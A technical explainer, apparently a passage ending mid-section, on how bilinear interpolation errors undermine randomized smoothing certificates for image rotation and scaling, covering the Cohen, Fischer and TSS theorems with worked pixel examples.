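# Interpolation error in randomized smoothing certificates for image rotation and scaling

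## Randomized smoothing, and how a computer rotates or scales an image

Randomized smoothing is a way of proving that an image classifier keeps giving the same answer when its input is altered within stated limits. The classifier labels many randomly changed copies of the image, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem converts its size into a guarantee, called a certificate. The first such guarantees covered small changes to pixel values. Later work extended them to changes that occur in ordinary photographs, such as when the camera is tilted or an object is nearer or farther away. The main methods come from *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) and *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021).

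Both groups ran into errors that arise when a computer rotates or scales an image. A digital image is a grid of numbers, and rotating or scaling it means computing new numbers between the old ones. As a result, two rotations in a row do not give quite the same image as one larger rotation. A sound certificate has to allow for such errors. Understanding how requires the smoothing theorem and the arithmetic a computer uses to rotate or scale an image.

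### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with an ordinary network f, the base classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define from it a second classifier g, the smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise ε adds an independent draw from a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each value. The user picks one σ for all images. Then g(x) is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x.

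Now suppose that f labels noisy copies of x as class c_A with probability at least p_A, and as any other given class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then, as Cohen and colleagues proved, g(x + δ) = c_A for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to a value of z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33.

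With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The vote at one image limits how different the vote at a neighbouring image can be, because the two clouds of noisy copies overlap. With two classes, the proof uses the worst possible f, which is the classifier that returns c_A least often around x + δ among all those that return it with probability p_A around x. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability of returning c_A around x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a change of length 1.0 can lower the majority from 99% to about 63%, and a change of length 1.16 can lower it to one half. A real network is unlikely to behave this badly,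 but the theorem has to cover this case because it makes no assumptions about f. For the same reason, the radius can't be improved without more information about f, since beyond R there is always some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer.

A larger σ allows a larger radius but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of test images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.00. They trained the base networks on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images may not learn to label noisy ones.

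### Estimating the probabilities, and abstaining

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. In practice it comes from counting, in four steps:

1. Label a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most frequent label as the guess for c_A.
2. Label a fresh, much larger batch of n copies (they used 100,000) and count the number k that receive this label.
3. Compute from k and n a lower confidence bound on the true probability, use it as p_A, and set p_B = 1 − p_A.
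4. If p_A exceeds one half, return the class together with R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the label that won the first count may have won partly by luck, in which case reusing that count would overstate the label's probability. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A is always safe, and it weakens the certificate only slightly when nearly all the remaining votes go to one runner-up, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical.

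The bound in step 3 is the 1934 Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the value of p at which k or more agreeing labels out of n would occur with probability exactly α, where α is the failure rate that the user will accept. It uses the binomial distribution rather than a large-sample approximation, so it exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of runs. With α = 0.001, reaching p_A = 0.99 requires about 99,100 agreeing labels out of 100,000, or at least 999 out of 1,000.

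The certified radius is limited even when all n labels agree. In that case the bound is α^(1/n), which for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Consistent with this limit, the procedure certified 29% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0 at this noise level. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

The prediction routine, which returns a label without a radius, can also abstain. It takes fewer samples, tests whether the leading label is ahead of the second by more than chance would explain, and abstains if it is not. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave the majority so small that the routine abstains most of the time, even though the certificate is valid.

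A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a wrong answer can be certified too, and so can an image that an attacker has already altered. Smoothed classifiers are therefore usually judged by certified accuracy, the share of test images that they label correctly and that also have a certificate of the stated size. Cohen and colleagues achieved certified accuracies on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

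### Why this radius does not cover a rotation

If a 224 × 224 greyscale picture is black on the left half and white on the right, hardly anyone would notice a one-degree rotation about its centre. But the rotation shifts the boundary by almost two pixels at the top and bottom edges, and the pixels the boundary crosses change from black to white or white to black. The ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is about 13, more than ten times the radius in the worked example. Adding more noise would not solve this, because certifying a radius of 13 with 100,000 samples would need σ of roughly 3.5 even if every noisy copy received the same label, and accuracy has already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.

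Photographs have softer edges than this, but many more of them. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares every test image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, with a copy that the program has scaled, rotated and shifted. No pair is close enough to count as a small change under the usual limits on ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) makes the same point with a single handwritten digit, plotting its distance from the original as it slides across the frame. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) notes that images close enough in such a norm look alike, but that images can also look alike when they are far apart.

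### The attacker who picks an angle

Measuring the attack in degrees therefore makes more sense. Fischer et al. and Li et al. use a threat model in which the attacker receives an image and chooses one number from a known range Γ. The number is either an angle, say from −30° to 30°, or a scale factor, say from 0.7 to 1.3. The attacker may know everything about the classifier and choose the worst value in the range. The certificate has to show that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every value in Γ.

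Ordinary networks do badly against this attacker. Fischer and colleagues tried 100 random angles within ±30° on each image and kept the most damaging one. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 56% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues report that attacks using scaling within ±30% lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 51.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 49.8% on ImageNet. When Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker combine rotations up to 30° with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 93% to 3%.

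With only one number to vary, an attacker can search a grid of values. Grid search is the strongest attack that Engstrom and colleagues found. It works much better than following the gradient of the network's loss, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle changes. But angles are continuous, so a grid search that finds no failure may still miss one between the grid points, and ruling that out takes a proof.

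### Computing the pixels of a rotated or scaled image

Rotation is exact in plane geometry, but a digital image has values only at whole-number coordinates, and a rotated grid point almost never lands on another grid point. Moving each old pixel to its new position would leave some pixels in the new image empty and give others two values. So programs work backwards from each pixel of the new image, computing where it came from in the old image and estimating the old image's value at that point.

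Number the columns 0 to W − 1 and the rows 0 to H − 1, so that the centre lies at c_W = (W − 1)/2 and c_H = (H − 1)/2. For a rotation by the angle γ, the new pixel (i, j) takes its value from the source point

x = c_W + (i − c_W) cos γ + (j − c_H) sin γ

y = c_H − (i − c_W) sin γ + (j − c_H) cos γ

This is a turn by −γ, since the program is undoing the rotation. (The picture turns anticlockwise if j counts upwards. Many image libraries number rows from the top, and there the same formulas turn it clockwise.) For scaling by a factor s, where s above 1 enlarges the picture, the source point is

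x = c_W + (i − c_W)/s

y = c_H + (j − c_H)/s

The source point usually falls between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the method in nearly all the work on these certificates, takes a weighted average of the four. Let a and b be the whole-number parts of x and y, and u = x − a and v = y − b the fractions left over. Writing p(a, b) for the old pixel value at column a and row b, the new value is

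(1 − u)(1 − v) p(a, b) + u(1 − v) p(a + 1, b) + (1 − u)v p(a, b + 1) + uv p(a + 1, b + 1)

The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result lies between the darkest and the brightest of the four neighbours. Colour images go through the same calculation once per channel. Fischer and colleagues use the same method but place their pixels at odd whole numbers, two units apart, so their formula contains factors of one half. Programs that store the result as 8-bit integers round each value to one of 256 levels, which adds a small error.

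Suppose a 5 × 5 image is black except for one white pixel of value 1 at (3, 3), and we rotate it by 30° about its centre, (2, 2). The new pixel at (3, 3) takes its value from about (3.37, 2.37) in the original image, where averaging gives the white pixel a weight of 0.63 × 0.37, so the new value is 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.43 at (2, 3), 0.27 at (2, 4), 0.10 at (3, 4) and black everywhere else. The rotation has turned one white pixel into four grey ones, the brightest with less than half the original value.

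Some source points fall outside the old image, so the program has to fill the corresponding pixels in the new image with some other value, which is called padding. Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both set these pixels to 0, which is black. A square image rotated by 30° gets black corners over about 15% of its area, and one shrunk to 0.7 of its size gets a black frame over about half. Rotation also loses the contents of the original corners, and enlargement loses the outer rim. With black padding, a pixel near the edge can jump from bright to black when its source point leaves the image, even if the angle or scale factor changes smoothly.

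Engstrom and colleagues also tried reflection padding, which fills the corners by mirroring the image at its border. When someone tilts a camera, the real scene fills the corners instead, as Li and colleagues point out. A certificate for rotations with black corners therefore does not, by itself, cover a photograph from a tilted camera.

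## Why two rotations on a pixel grid do not equal one

Because the attacker chooses a rotation angle, the smoothed classifier can randomize the angle instead of adding noise to every pixel. It rotates the image by many random angles and returns the most frequent label. Fischer and colleagues proved that this gives a certificate in degrees, provided that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of their angles, a condition that fails on a pixel grid.

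### The theorem for composable transformations

Write ψ_β for a transformation with parameter β, for example a rotation by β degrees. The transformation is composable if, for all β and γ,

ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x)

The smoothed classifier is then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(ψ_β(x)) = c) is largest, with β ~ N(0, σ²)

where σ is now in degrees. Let p_A and p_B bound the vote shares as before, but over randomly turned copies of x. Theorem 3.2 of Fischer and colleagues says that g(ψ_γ(x)) = c_A for every γ with |γ| < r_γ, where

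r_γ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The printed theorem has ≤ instead of <, but the proof gives only the strict inequality. If the transformation has several parameters, β and γ are vectors and the ℓ2 norm of γ replaces |γ|.

This radius has the same formula as the one for pixel noise, but it is measured in degrees. With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 70°. If p_B is set to 1 − p_A, p_A only has to exceed 84% to cover rotations up to 30° at the same σ. The copies are rotated without added pixel noise, so a larger σ does not obscure the image.

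A second part of the theorem covers a classifier that behaves like f only with probability 1 − ρ and may return anything otherwise. It replaces p_A with p_A − ρ and p_B with p_B + ρ. With ρ = 0.001, the 70° in the example shrinks to about 69°. This part matters when a bound on the interpolation error holds only with high probability.

### The step that needs composition

Computing g at the rotated image ψ_γ(x) requires the labels that f gives to the images ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)). If the transformation is composable, each of these is ψ_{β+γ}(x), the original rotated once by β+γ. Let F(z) = f(ψ_z(x)) be the label that f gives to the original rotated by z, so that F is a fixed function of a single number. The votes at x and at the rotated image both weight this F by a bell curve, centred on 0 for x and on γ for the rotated image.

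From here the argument is the same as for pixel noise. The overlap of the two curves limits how much the votes can differ, and r_γ is the angle at which another class could, in the worst case, get as many votes as the predicted class.

The proof uses composition in a single line, where Fischer and colleagues write the vote at the rotated image in terms of ψ_{β+γ}. The rest of the proof concerns Gaussian distributions. But if ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) does not equal ψ_{β+γ}(x), the images ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) need not belong to the family ψ_z(x), and f may give them any labels. A 99% majority at x then implies nothing about the majority at the rotated image. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, describe the same problem as a lack of overlap between the two sets of random copies.

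### Ideal rotations form a group, interpolated ones do not

If a picture has a brightness at every point of the plane, rotating it about a fixed centre by γ and then by β is the same as rotating it by β + γ. Rotating it by 0 leaves it unchanged, and rotating it by −γ undoes a rotation by γ. These rotations form a group, and the theorem applies to them directly.

Ideal scalings also form a group, but their factors multiply, as *DISCO* (2021) explains. Enlarging by 1.2 twice enlarges by 1.44. The theorem needs parameters that add, so the parameter has to be the logarithm of the factor, since ln 1.2 + ln 1.2 = ln 1.44. The range of factors from 0.7 to 1.3 then becomes −0.357 to 0.262. The certified radius r_γ extends equally in both directions, so it must exceed 0.357 to cover the whole range, and it then also covers enlargements up to 1.43.

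A program does something else. It applies the ideal transformation T and then an interpolation I to get values on the grid. Fischer and colleagues write the combination as T^I. After the first turn only the grid values are left, and the second turn has to start from those. The difference between the two routes is the composition error,

ε(β, γ, x) = T^I_β(T^I_γ(x)) − T^I_{β+γ}(x)

and E stands for an upper bound on its length ‖ε‖₂.

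Moving each pixel to the nearest grid point instead of averaging does not solve the problem. *Rotation on the digital plane* (2021) shows that this mapping is one-to-one at multiples of 90°, but that at other angles some pixels usually land on the same grid point and other points stay empty. As *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations* notes, a program therefore can't rotate an image step by step this way without keeping a copy of the original, or at least a second layer for the pixels that collide. Guihéneuf (2015), in *Discretizations of isometries*, proves that a long sequence of such rotations in general destroys all the information in the image. As a practical illustration, the paper includes a 500 × 684 photograph that was badly blurred after consumer software rotated it 40 times by random angles.

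Rotations can compose even on a finite grid. *Unitary rotation of pixellated polychromatic images* (Urzúa and Wolf, 2022) uses a rotation that does so and can be undone exactly, but it produces ripples around sharp edges. An attacker who uses ordinary image software will not rotate images this way, so a certificate for such rotations would not cover the attack.

Shrinking is worse than rotation because a smaller picture has fewer pixels to hold the content. *Deep Scale-spaces* (2019) points out that no enlargement can undo it. For example, shrinking the row (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) to half its size about the middle pixel samples the old row only at positions 0, 2 and 4, counting from 0, or outside it. This misses the 1 at position 1, so the result is entirely black. Enlarging it by a factor of 2 leaves it black, although the logarithms of the two scale factors add up to 0.

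### Two examples by hand

The simplest case is a shift along a single row. Shifting (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) half a pixel to the right replaces each value with the average of two old neighbours, which gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). A second half-pixel shift gives (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). A single shift by a whole pixel needs no averaging and gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two results differ by (0, 0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25), whose ℓ2 length is √0.375, or about 0.61.

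To illustrate this for rotation, we use a 5 × 5 image that is black except for one white pixel at (3, 2), directly beside the centre at (2, 2). We rotate it twice by 45°, using the source-point formulas and black padding, and compare the result with a single 90° rotation. Pixels not listed in the table are black throughout.

| Pixel (column, row) | Start | 45° once | 45° twice | 90° once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
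| (3, 2) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The 0.38 is interpolated at the source point (2.71, 2.71), where the pixel at (3, 3) has weight 0.50 and those at (3, 2) and (2, 3) have weight 0.21 each, so the value is 0.50 × 0.59 + 2 × 0.21 × 0.21. The single turn by 90° is exact because it maps every grid point to a grid point. The two results are about 0.68 apart. The brightness in the doubly turned image also adds up to only 0.91, since bilinear interpolation does not preserve the total.

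The effect is much less visible in a photograph. Li and colleagues show a photograph rotated twice by 15° next to the same photograph rotated once by 30°, and the two look nearly alike. However, the theorem requires them to be exactly equal.

### Three sources of error

In *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, Bounja and Sakat (2026) show how bilinear interpolation changes a pixel's value when the sampling point moves along the row by a fraction t of a pixel. The change is t times the average slope at the pixel, plus |t|/2 times the second difference, p(a + 1) − 2p(a) + p(a − 1). Reversing the shift flips the sign of the slope term but not of the second-difference term, so moving back adds to the second-difference term instead of cancelling it.

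Shifting a row of pixels by t and back changes each pixel away from the border by exactly t(1 − t) times its second difference. In the row with one white pixel, a shift by a tenth of a pixel and back leaves an error of 0.22. The difference between two shifts by a tenth in the same direction and one shift by a fifth is only 0.02. For small movements, undoing a transformation is therefore far less accurate than continuing it. The second difference is zero in plain areas and even gradients but large at edges and in fine texture, so this part of the error depends heavily on the image.

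Content that crosses the image border is lost, even without averaging. Shifting the row (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) one whole pixel to the right with black padding, then one pixel to the left, leaves it entirely black. Li and colleagues note that whole-pixel shifts with black padding are not additive for this reason, and they instead use reflection padding, which they treat as additive. But reflection padding does not recover the lost pixel on a finite row either. Shifting (a, b, c) one pixel right and then one pixel left gives a row that ends in a copy of a or b, depending on the reflection convention, instead of c.

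Rotation causes much larger losses. A single 90° rotation leaves a white 224 × 224 greyscale square entirely white, but two 45° rotations cut off its corners and leave about 17% of it black, an ℓ2 error of about 93. The largest composition error that Fischer and colleagues observed on unprocessed ImageNet photographs was about 76, and it fell to about 9 when they blacked out everything outside a central circle (vignetting). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose corners are already black, vignetting lowered the largest error only from 2.51 to 2.47.

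The pixel values the program fills in at the border also affect the classifier directly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports that networks on CIFAR-10 were more robust to a sideways turn of the camera when the padding repeated image content than when it added a stark border.

Rounding a value between 0 and 1 to store it as an 8-bit integer changes it by up to 1/510. That is negligible for one pixel, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if each is off by the maximum, the ℓ2 error is 0.76. For a 32 × 32 colour image, it is 0.11. Each rotation ends with rounding, so a double rotation includes two rounding steps. Fischer and colleagues include rounding error in all their estimates of E.

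They also give a case without interpolation, which is changing the volume of a recording. A change of β decibels multiplies the signal by 10^(β/20), and decibels add exactly, so the theorem applies in exact arithmetic. With 16-bit storage, the error bound was still at most 0.0055 for 92 of 100 altered recordings. It was far larger for the other eight because amplification had pushed parts of the signal beyond the largest value the format can store, and the program had cut them off at that value.

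### An attacked image cannot be turned back

With pixel noise, a certificate for either the original or the perturbed image can cover the other. Suppose someone receives x′ = x + δ and, without the original image x, proves that the answer is constant within distance R of x′. If ‖δ‖₂ < R, then x lies within that distance, so x and x′ get the same answer.

This argument fails for rotations. Let x′ be the original image x rotated by an angle γ between −30° and 30°, and suppose the label is provably constant for every further rotation of x′ by up to 30°. Those rotations include one by −γ, but it does not give back x. In the 5 × 5 example, rotating the image by 45° and then by −45° returns the white pixel to (3, 2) with a value of 0.38 instead of 1, and the ℓ2 distance from the original is again 0.68. Even a defender who knows the attacker's angle can't recover the original by rotating back. Robustness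 around x′ therefore does not imply that x′ gets the same label as x.

A valid proof has to bound ε, starting either from x or from every image that could have produced x′. Fischer and colleagues then account for the error with a second layer of smoothing, over pixel noise.

### What happens when the error is ignored

Fischer and colleagues apply the theorem to interpolated rotations anyway, as if they composed. They call this BaseSPT and present it as a heuristic defence, without a certificate. They took networks with no special training and smoothed them over 1,000 random angles with σ = 30°. They then ran the same ±30° attack as before three times on each of 1,000 images, each time keeping whichever of 100 random angles gave the highest loss, and tested both classifiers on the resulting 3,000 images. Besides the familiar data sets, they used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing)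 and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

| Data set | Plain network, no attack | Plain network, attacked | BaseSPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| GTSRB | 91% | 30% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no retraining and takes about one second per image on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The gains for shifts varied more between datasets. With shifts of up to 4 pixels in each direction, accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 79% on CIFAR-10 and from 3% to 53% on MNIST. The attack appears to have used the plain network's loss to choose its parameters, because the smoothed classifier returns only a label. An attacker who searches for angles that fool the smoothed classifier might lower accuracy further.

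BaseSPT also produces a number r_γ for each image, but this is not a certified radius. To test whether it holds in practice, Fischer and colleagues computed r_γ from 2,000 random rotations for each of 30 images per data set. They then rotated each image by random angles within ±r_γ and checked whether the smoothed classifier changed its answer. The appendix text gives 100 such angles per image, while the results caption has "30 samples", which may mean the 30 images. An image counts as a violation if at least one angle changes the answer.

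The experimenters repeated the test on every data set except ImageNet, using networks they had retrained on images with a circular mask. Finally, on the same masked images, they replaced the two rotations with a single rotation of the original through β + γ, which is possible only because they know the attacker's angle.

| Data set | Median r_γ | Violations | Median r_γ, masked | Violations, masked | Violations, masked, single rotation |
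|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.3° | 0 of 30 | 28.3° | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.5° | 1 of 30 | 17.1° | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.2° | 14 of 30 | 11.5° | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GTSRB | 20.9° | 0 of 30 | 25.3° | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| ImageNet | 27.1° | 1 of 30 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Fischer and colleagues later corrected other results in the paper because of an implementation bug, but these figures are the same in the original *Supplementary Material for Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*.

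The last column suggests that the second interpolation causes the violations. On CIFAR-10, they drop from 10 to 0 with a single rotation, even though the networks, images and kind of sampling are the same. Keeping the sampling the same matters because a smoothed classifier's answer comes from random samples and could change by chance near the edge of the radius, causing violations unrelated to interpolation.

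Thirty images are too few for finer conclusions. For the unmasked CIFAR-10 images, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true share of violations is 28% to 66%. The drop from 14 violations to 10 with the mask could be due to chance, and the retrained networks also had a smaller median radius, which left a smaller range in which violations could occur. On MNIST and GTSRB, finding no violations in 30 images is compatible with failures on nearly one image in ten, and the search tried only a limited number of angles on each image.

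## Deciding whether a transformation needs an error bound

Whether a certificate against an image transformation needs an error bound depends on what happens when a program applies the transformation twice. If the result always equals a single application with some other parameter, smoothing over the parameter gives a certificate without an error term. Otherwise the certificate needs a bound on a distance between images. Li and colleagues organise TSS around this distinction. They call a transformation resolvable if a single application can always replace two, and they put rotation and scaling in a wider category, differentially resolvable transformations.

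### What resolvable means

Write φ(x, α) for the image x transformed with parameter α, which may be one number or several. The parameter has to fix the output completely, so an effect such as falling snow qualifies only if the parameter also determines where the flakes are. Definition 2 in TSS calls φ resolvable if every α has a resolving function γ_α such that, for all images x and all β,

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β))

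The function γ_α must be continuously differentiable and one-to-one, and its Jacobian determinant must never be zero. γ_α may depend on both parameters but not on the image. If γ_α(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive, which Fischer and colleagues call composable.

The certificate rests on a comparison of two smoothing distributions. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be random parameters with densities f₀ and f₁, and suppose that under ε₀ the base classifier returns c_A with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, identifies the classifier for which c_A loses most when ε₁ replaces ε₀. This classifier returns c_A where the ratio f₁/f₀ is smallest, on a set of parameters that has probability p_A under ε₀. Let ξ(p_A) be the probability of the same set under ε₁. Then c_A keeps at least the share ξ(p_A), and no other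 class can get more than 1 − ξ(1 − p_B). Theorem 1 concludes that both distributions give the same answer if

ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1

Corollary 1 applies this to an attack. A defender who receives φ(x, α) and transforms it by a random ε₀ obtains φ(x, γ_α(ε₀)), so the votes are those x would get under the distribution ε₁ = γ_α(ε₀). If this ε₁ satisfies the condition, x and φ(x, α) get the same answer.

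The requirements on γ_α ensure that ε₁ has a density. If γ_α mapped an interval of β to one value, that value would have positive probability under ε₁ and none under ε₀. The votes at x would then not constrain the classifier's output at that value. For an additive transformation with normal noise, ξ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |α|/σ), and the condition becomes |α| < r_γ, the radius that Fischer and colleagues derived.

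### Sorting the common transformations

The table gives the result of the test in exact arithmetic. Several entries hold only under conditions that a real program may break.

| Transformation | Parameter that replaces the two steps | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur with squared radius α | α + β | additive |
| Brightness, x + b | b₁ + b₂ | additive |
| Contrast, e^k · x | k₁ + k₂ | additive |
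| Gamma correction, x to the power q | q₁q₂ | additive in ln q |
| Contrast with brightness, e^k(x + b) | (k₁ + k₂, b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂) | resolvable, not additive |
| Whole-pixel shift, content wraps round | sum of the shifts | additive |
| Whole-pixel shift, reflection padding | none at the border | additive according to TSS |
| Whole-pixel shift, black padding | none | not resolvable |
| Rotation, bilinear | none | not resolvable |
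| Scaling, bilinear | none | not resolvable |

**Gaussian blur** averages each pixel with its surroundings, using weights from a bell curve. When one blur follows another, their squared radii add, so blurs of radius 3 and 4 equal a single blur of radius 5. Blur parameters can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw the squared radius from an exponential distribution. With rate λ, the certificate covers every squared radius below −ln(1 − p_A + p_B)/λ. In their main ImageNet setting, the distribution has a mean of 10, so covering squared radii up to 36 requires p_A above 98.6%, with p_B = 1 − p_A.

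The proof treats the Gaussian as continuous, but a program samples it at whole pixels, which is inaccurate for narrow blurs. In a row with one white pixel, with the sampled weights normalised to add up to 1, two blurs of squared radius 0.25 leave 0.64 at the white pixel, while one blur of squared radius 0.5 leaves 0.56. The two resulting rows are about 0.10 apart in ℓ2 distance. For two blurs of squared radius 1 and one of squared radius 2, the values at that pixel differ by only about 0.00003.

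**Brightness and contrast** changes compose only if every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues certify these changes without clipping, but an attacker who saves the result as an ordinary image file has to clip it. For example, brightening pixels of 0.9 and 0.2 by 0.3 with clipping, then darkening them by 0.3, gives 0.7 and 0.2, which no single brightness change can do. Gamma correction avoids this problem because it keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so rounding is the only remaining source of error.

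When the attacker changes contrast and brightness together, the defender's random brightness change acts on an image whose contrast has already changed. If the noise in b has standard deviation τ, its effect on the original image has standard deviation e^(−k)τ. Li and colleagues therefore convert p_A into a lower bound that holds for this altered noise, then apply the usual Gaussian condition. Raising the contrast by 40% lowers a vote of 99% only to 98.6%, but reducing the contrast by 40% lowers it to 87.8%, because the noise becomes wider.

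Resolvable transformations need no bound on image distances, but each may need its own derivation. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces that derivation with a numerical estimate of how fast the vote can change with the parameters. The method handles combinations such as gamma correction with contrast. It does not extend to non-resolvable transformations, and the paper leaves the differentially resolvable ones to future work.

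*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition, in which a transformation is resolvable if applying it with parameters θ and ξ in turn equals applying it once with a parameter γ(θ, ξ), and non-resolvable otherwise. It also applies the additive Gaussian radius to any transformation whose two applications commute. That is a mistake, because the radius requires the parameters to add, and commuting doesn't guarantee this. Two contrast increases of 40% commute, but together they increase contrast by 96%, not 80%. The formula is valid if the parameter is the logarithm of the contrast factor.

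### Checking the claim about shifts

Gaussian noise gives fractional shifts, so Li and colleagues round each shift to the nearest whole pixel and call the result additive. With rounding, two shifts of 0.4 pixels leave the image where it was, whereas one shift of 0.8 moves it by a pixel. The parameters add only when the attacker's α is a whole number, because adding a whole number before or after rounding makes no difference. (Exact halves can be an exception, but continuous noise hits them with probability zero.)

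For any other α, the resolving function is γ_α(β) = [α] + β, where [α] is the rounded value. This function meets every requirement of Definition 2, so rounding does not prevent a certificate. To be safe, the radius should be read as covering only the whole-pixel shifts within it. With a certified radius of 2.7 pixels, for example, a parameter of 2.6 lies inside the radius but rounds to a shift of 3 pixels, which the certificate does not cover. An attacker who shifts the image by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation is using a different transformation, which blurs the image and is not resolvable.

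The border is a more serious problem. As the last section showed, reflection padding does not restore pixels that have left the image, so a proof that assumes additivity does not strictly cover shifts with this padding, even shifts by whole pixels. The discrepancy affects only a strip along the edges, but the base classifier could react to that strip.

Li and colleagues point out a way around this for black padding, which also works for reflection padding. The number of whole-pixel shifts is finite, so a program can try them all on the plain classifier, without smoothing or an error bound. There are 197 shifts of at most 8 pixels in any direction and 31,417 of at most 100 pixels. Even the larger number is below the 100,000 random copies they use to certify one image against a resolvable transformation.

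### Why rotation and scaling fail

No resolving function works for rotation, whether it adds the angles or combines them in some other way. In the 5 × 5 example, one white pixel lay directly to the right of the centre, and two 45° turns left grey values on both sides of the centre, at (3, 2) and (1, 2). A single rotation takes the values of these two pixels from source points directly opposite each other across the centre. The white pixel contributes only to source points to the right of the centre, so no single rotation can make both pixels grey.

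Two successive scalings cannot always be replaced by a single one, because the same factor would have to work for all images. In the last section, shrinking to half size and then enlarging by 2 turned the row (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) black, but the same two steps leave an entirely white row white. A single scaling keeps the white row white only if its factor is at least 1, because shrinking adds black padding at the ends. But no factor of at least 1 turns (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) black.

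Transformations can fail to compose even without interpolation. *TPC* (2022) applies the same ideas to point clouds, which store the coordinates of points instead of a grid of brightness values. Rotations of these points compose exactly, apart from rounding, but tapering an object towards one end does not. If a taper multiplies the width at height z by 1 + αz, applying a second one with parameter β gives a combined factor of (1 + αz)(1 + βz), which no single taper can produce because of the αβz² term.

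### Covering the range with samples

For transformations that fail the test, TSS uses a second, resolvable transformation as a link. Call it ψ, which here no longer stands for a rotation. Definition 3 says that ψ resolves φ if, for every image x, there is a function δ_x such that for all α and β

φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δ_x(α, β))

Both φ(x, α) and φ(x, β) are computed from the original image, so neither involves a second rotation. Unlike a resolving function, the link δ_x may depend on the image.

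The usual choice is ψ(x, δ) = x + δ, with δ_x(α, β) = φ(x, α) − φ(x, β). An image rotated by 11° then equals the same image rotated by 10° plus a difference image.

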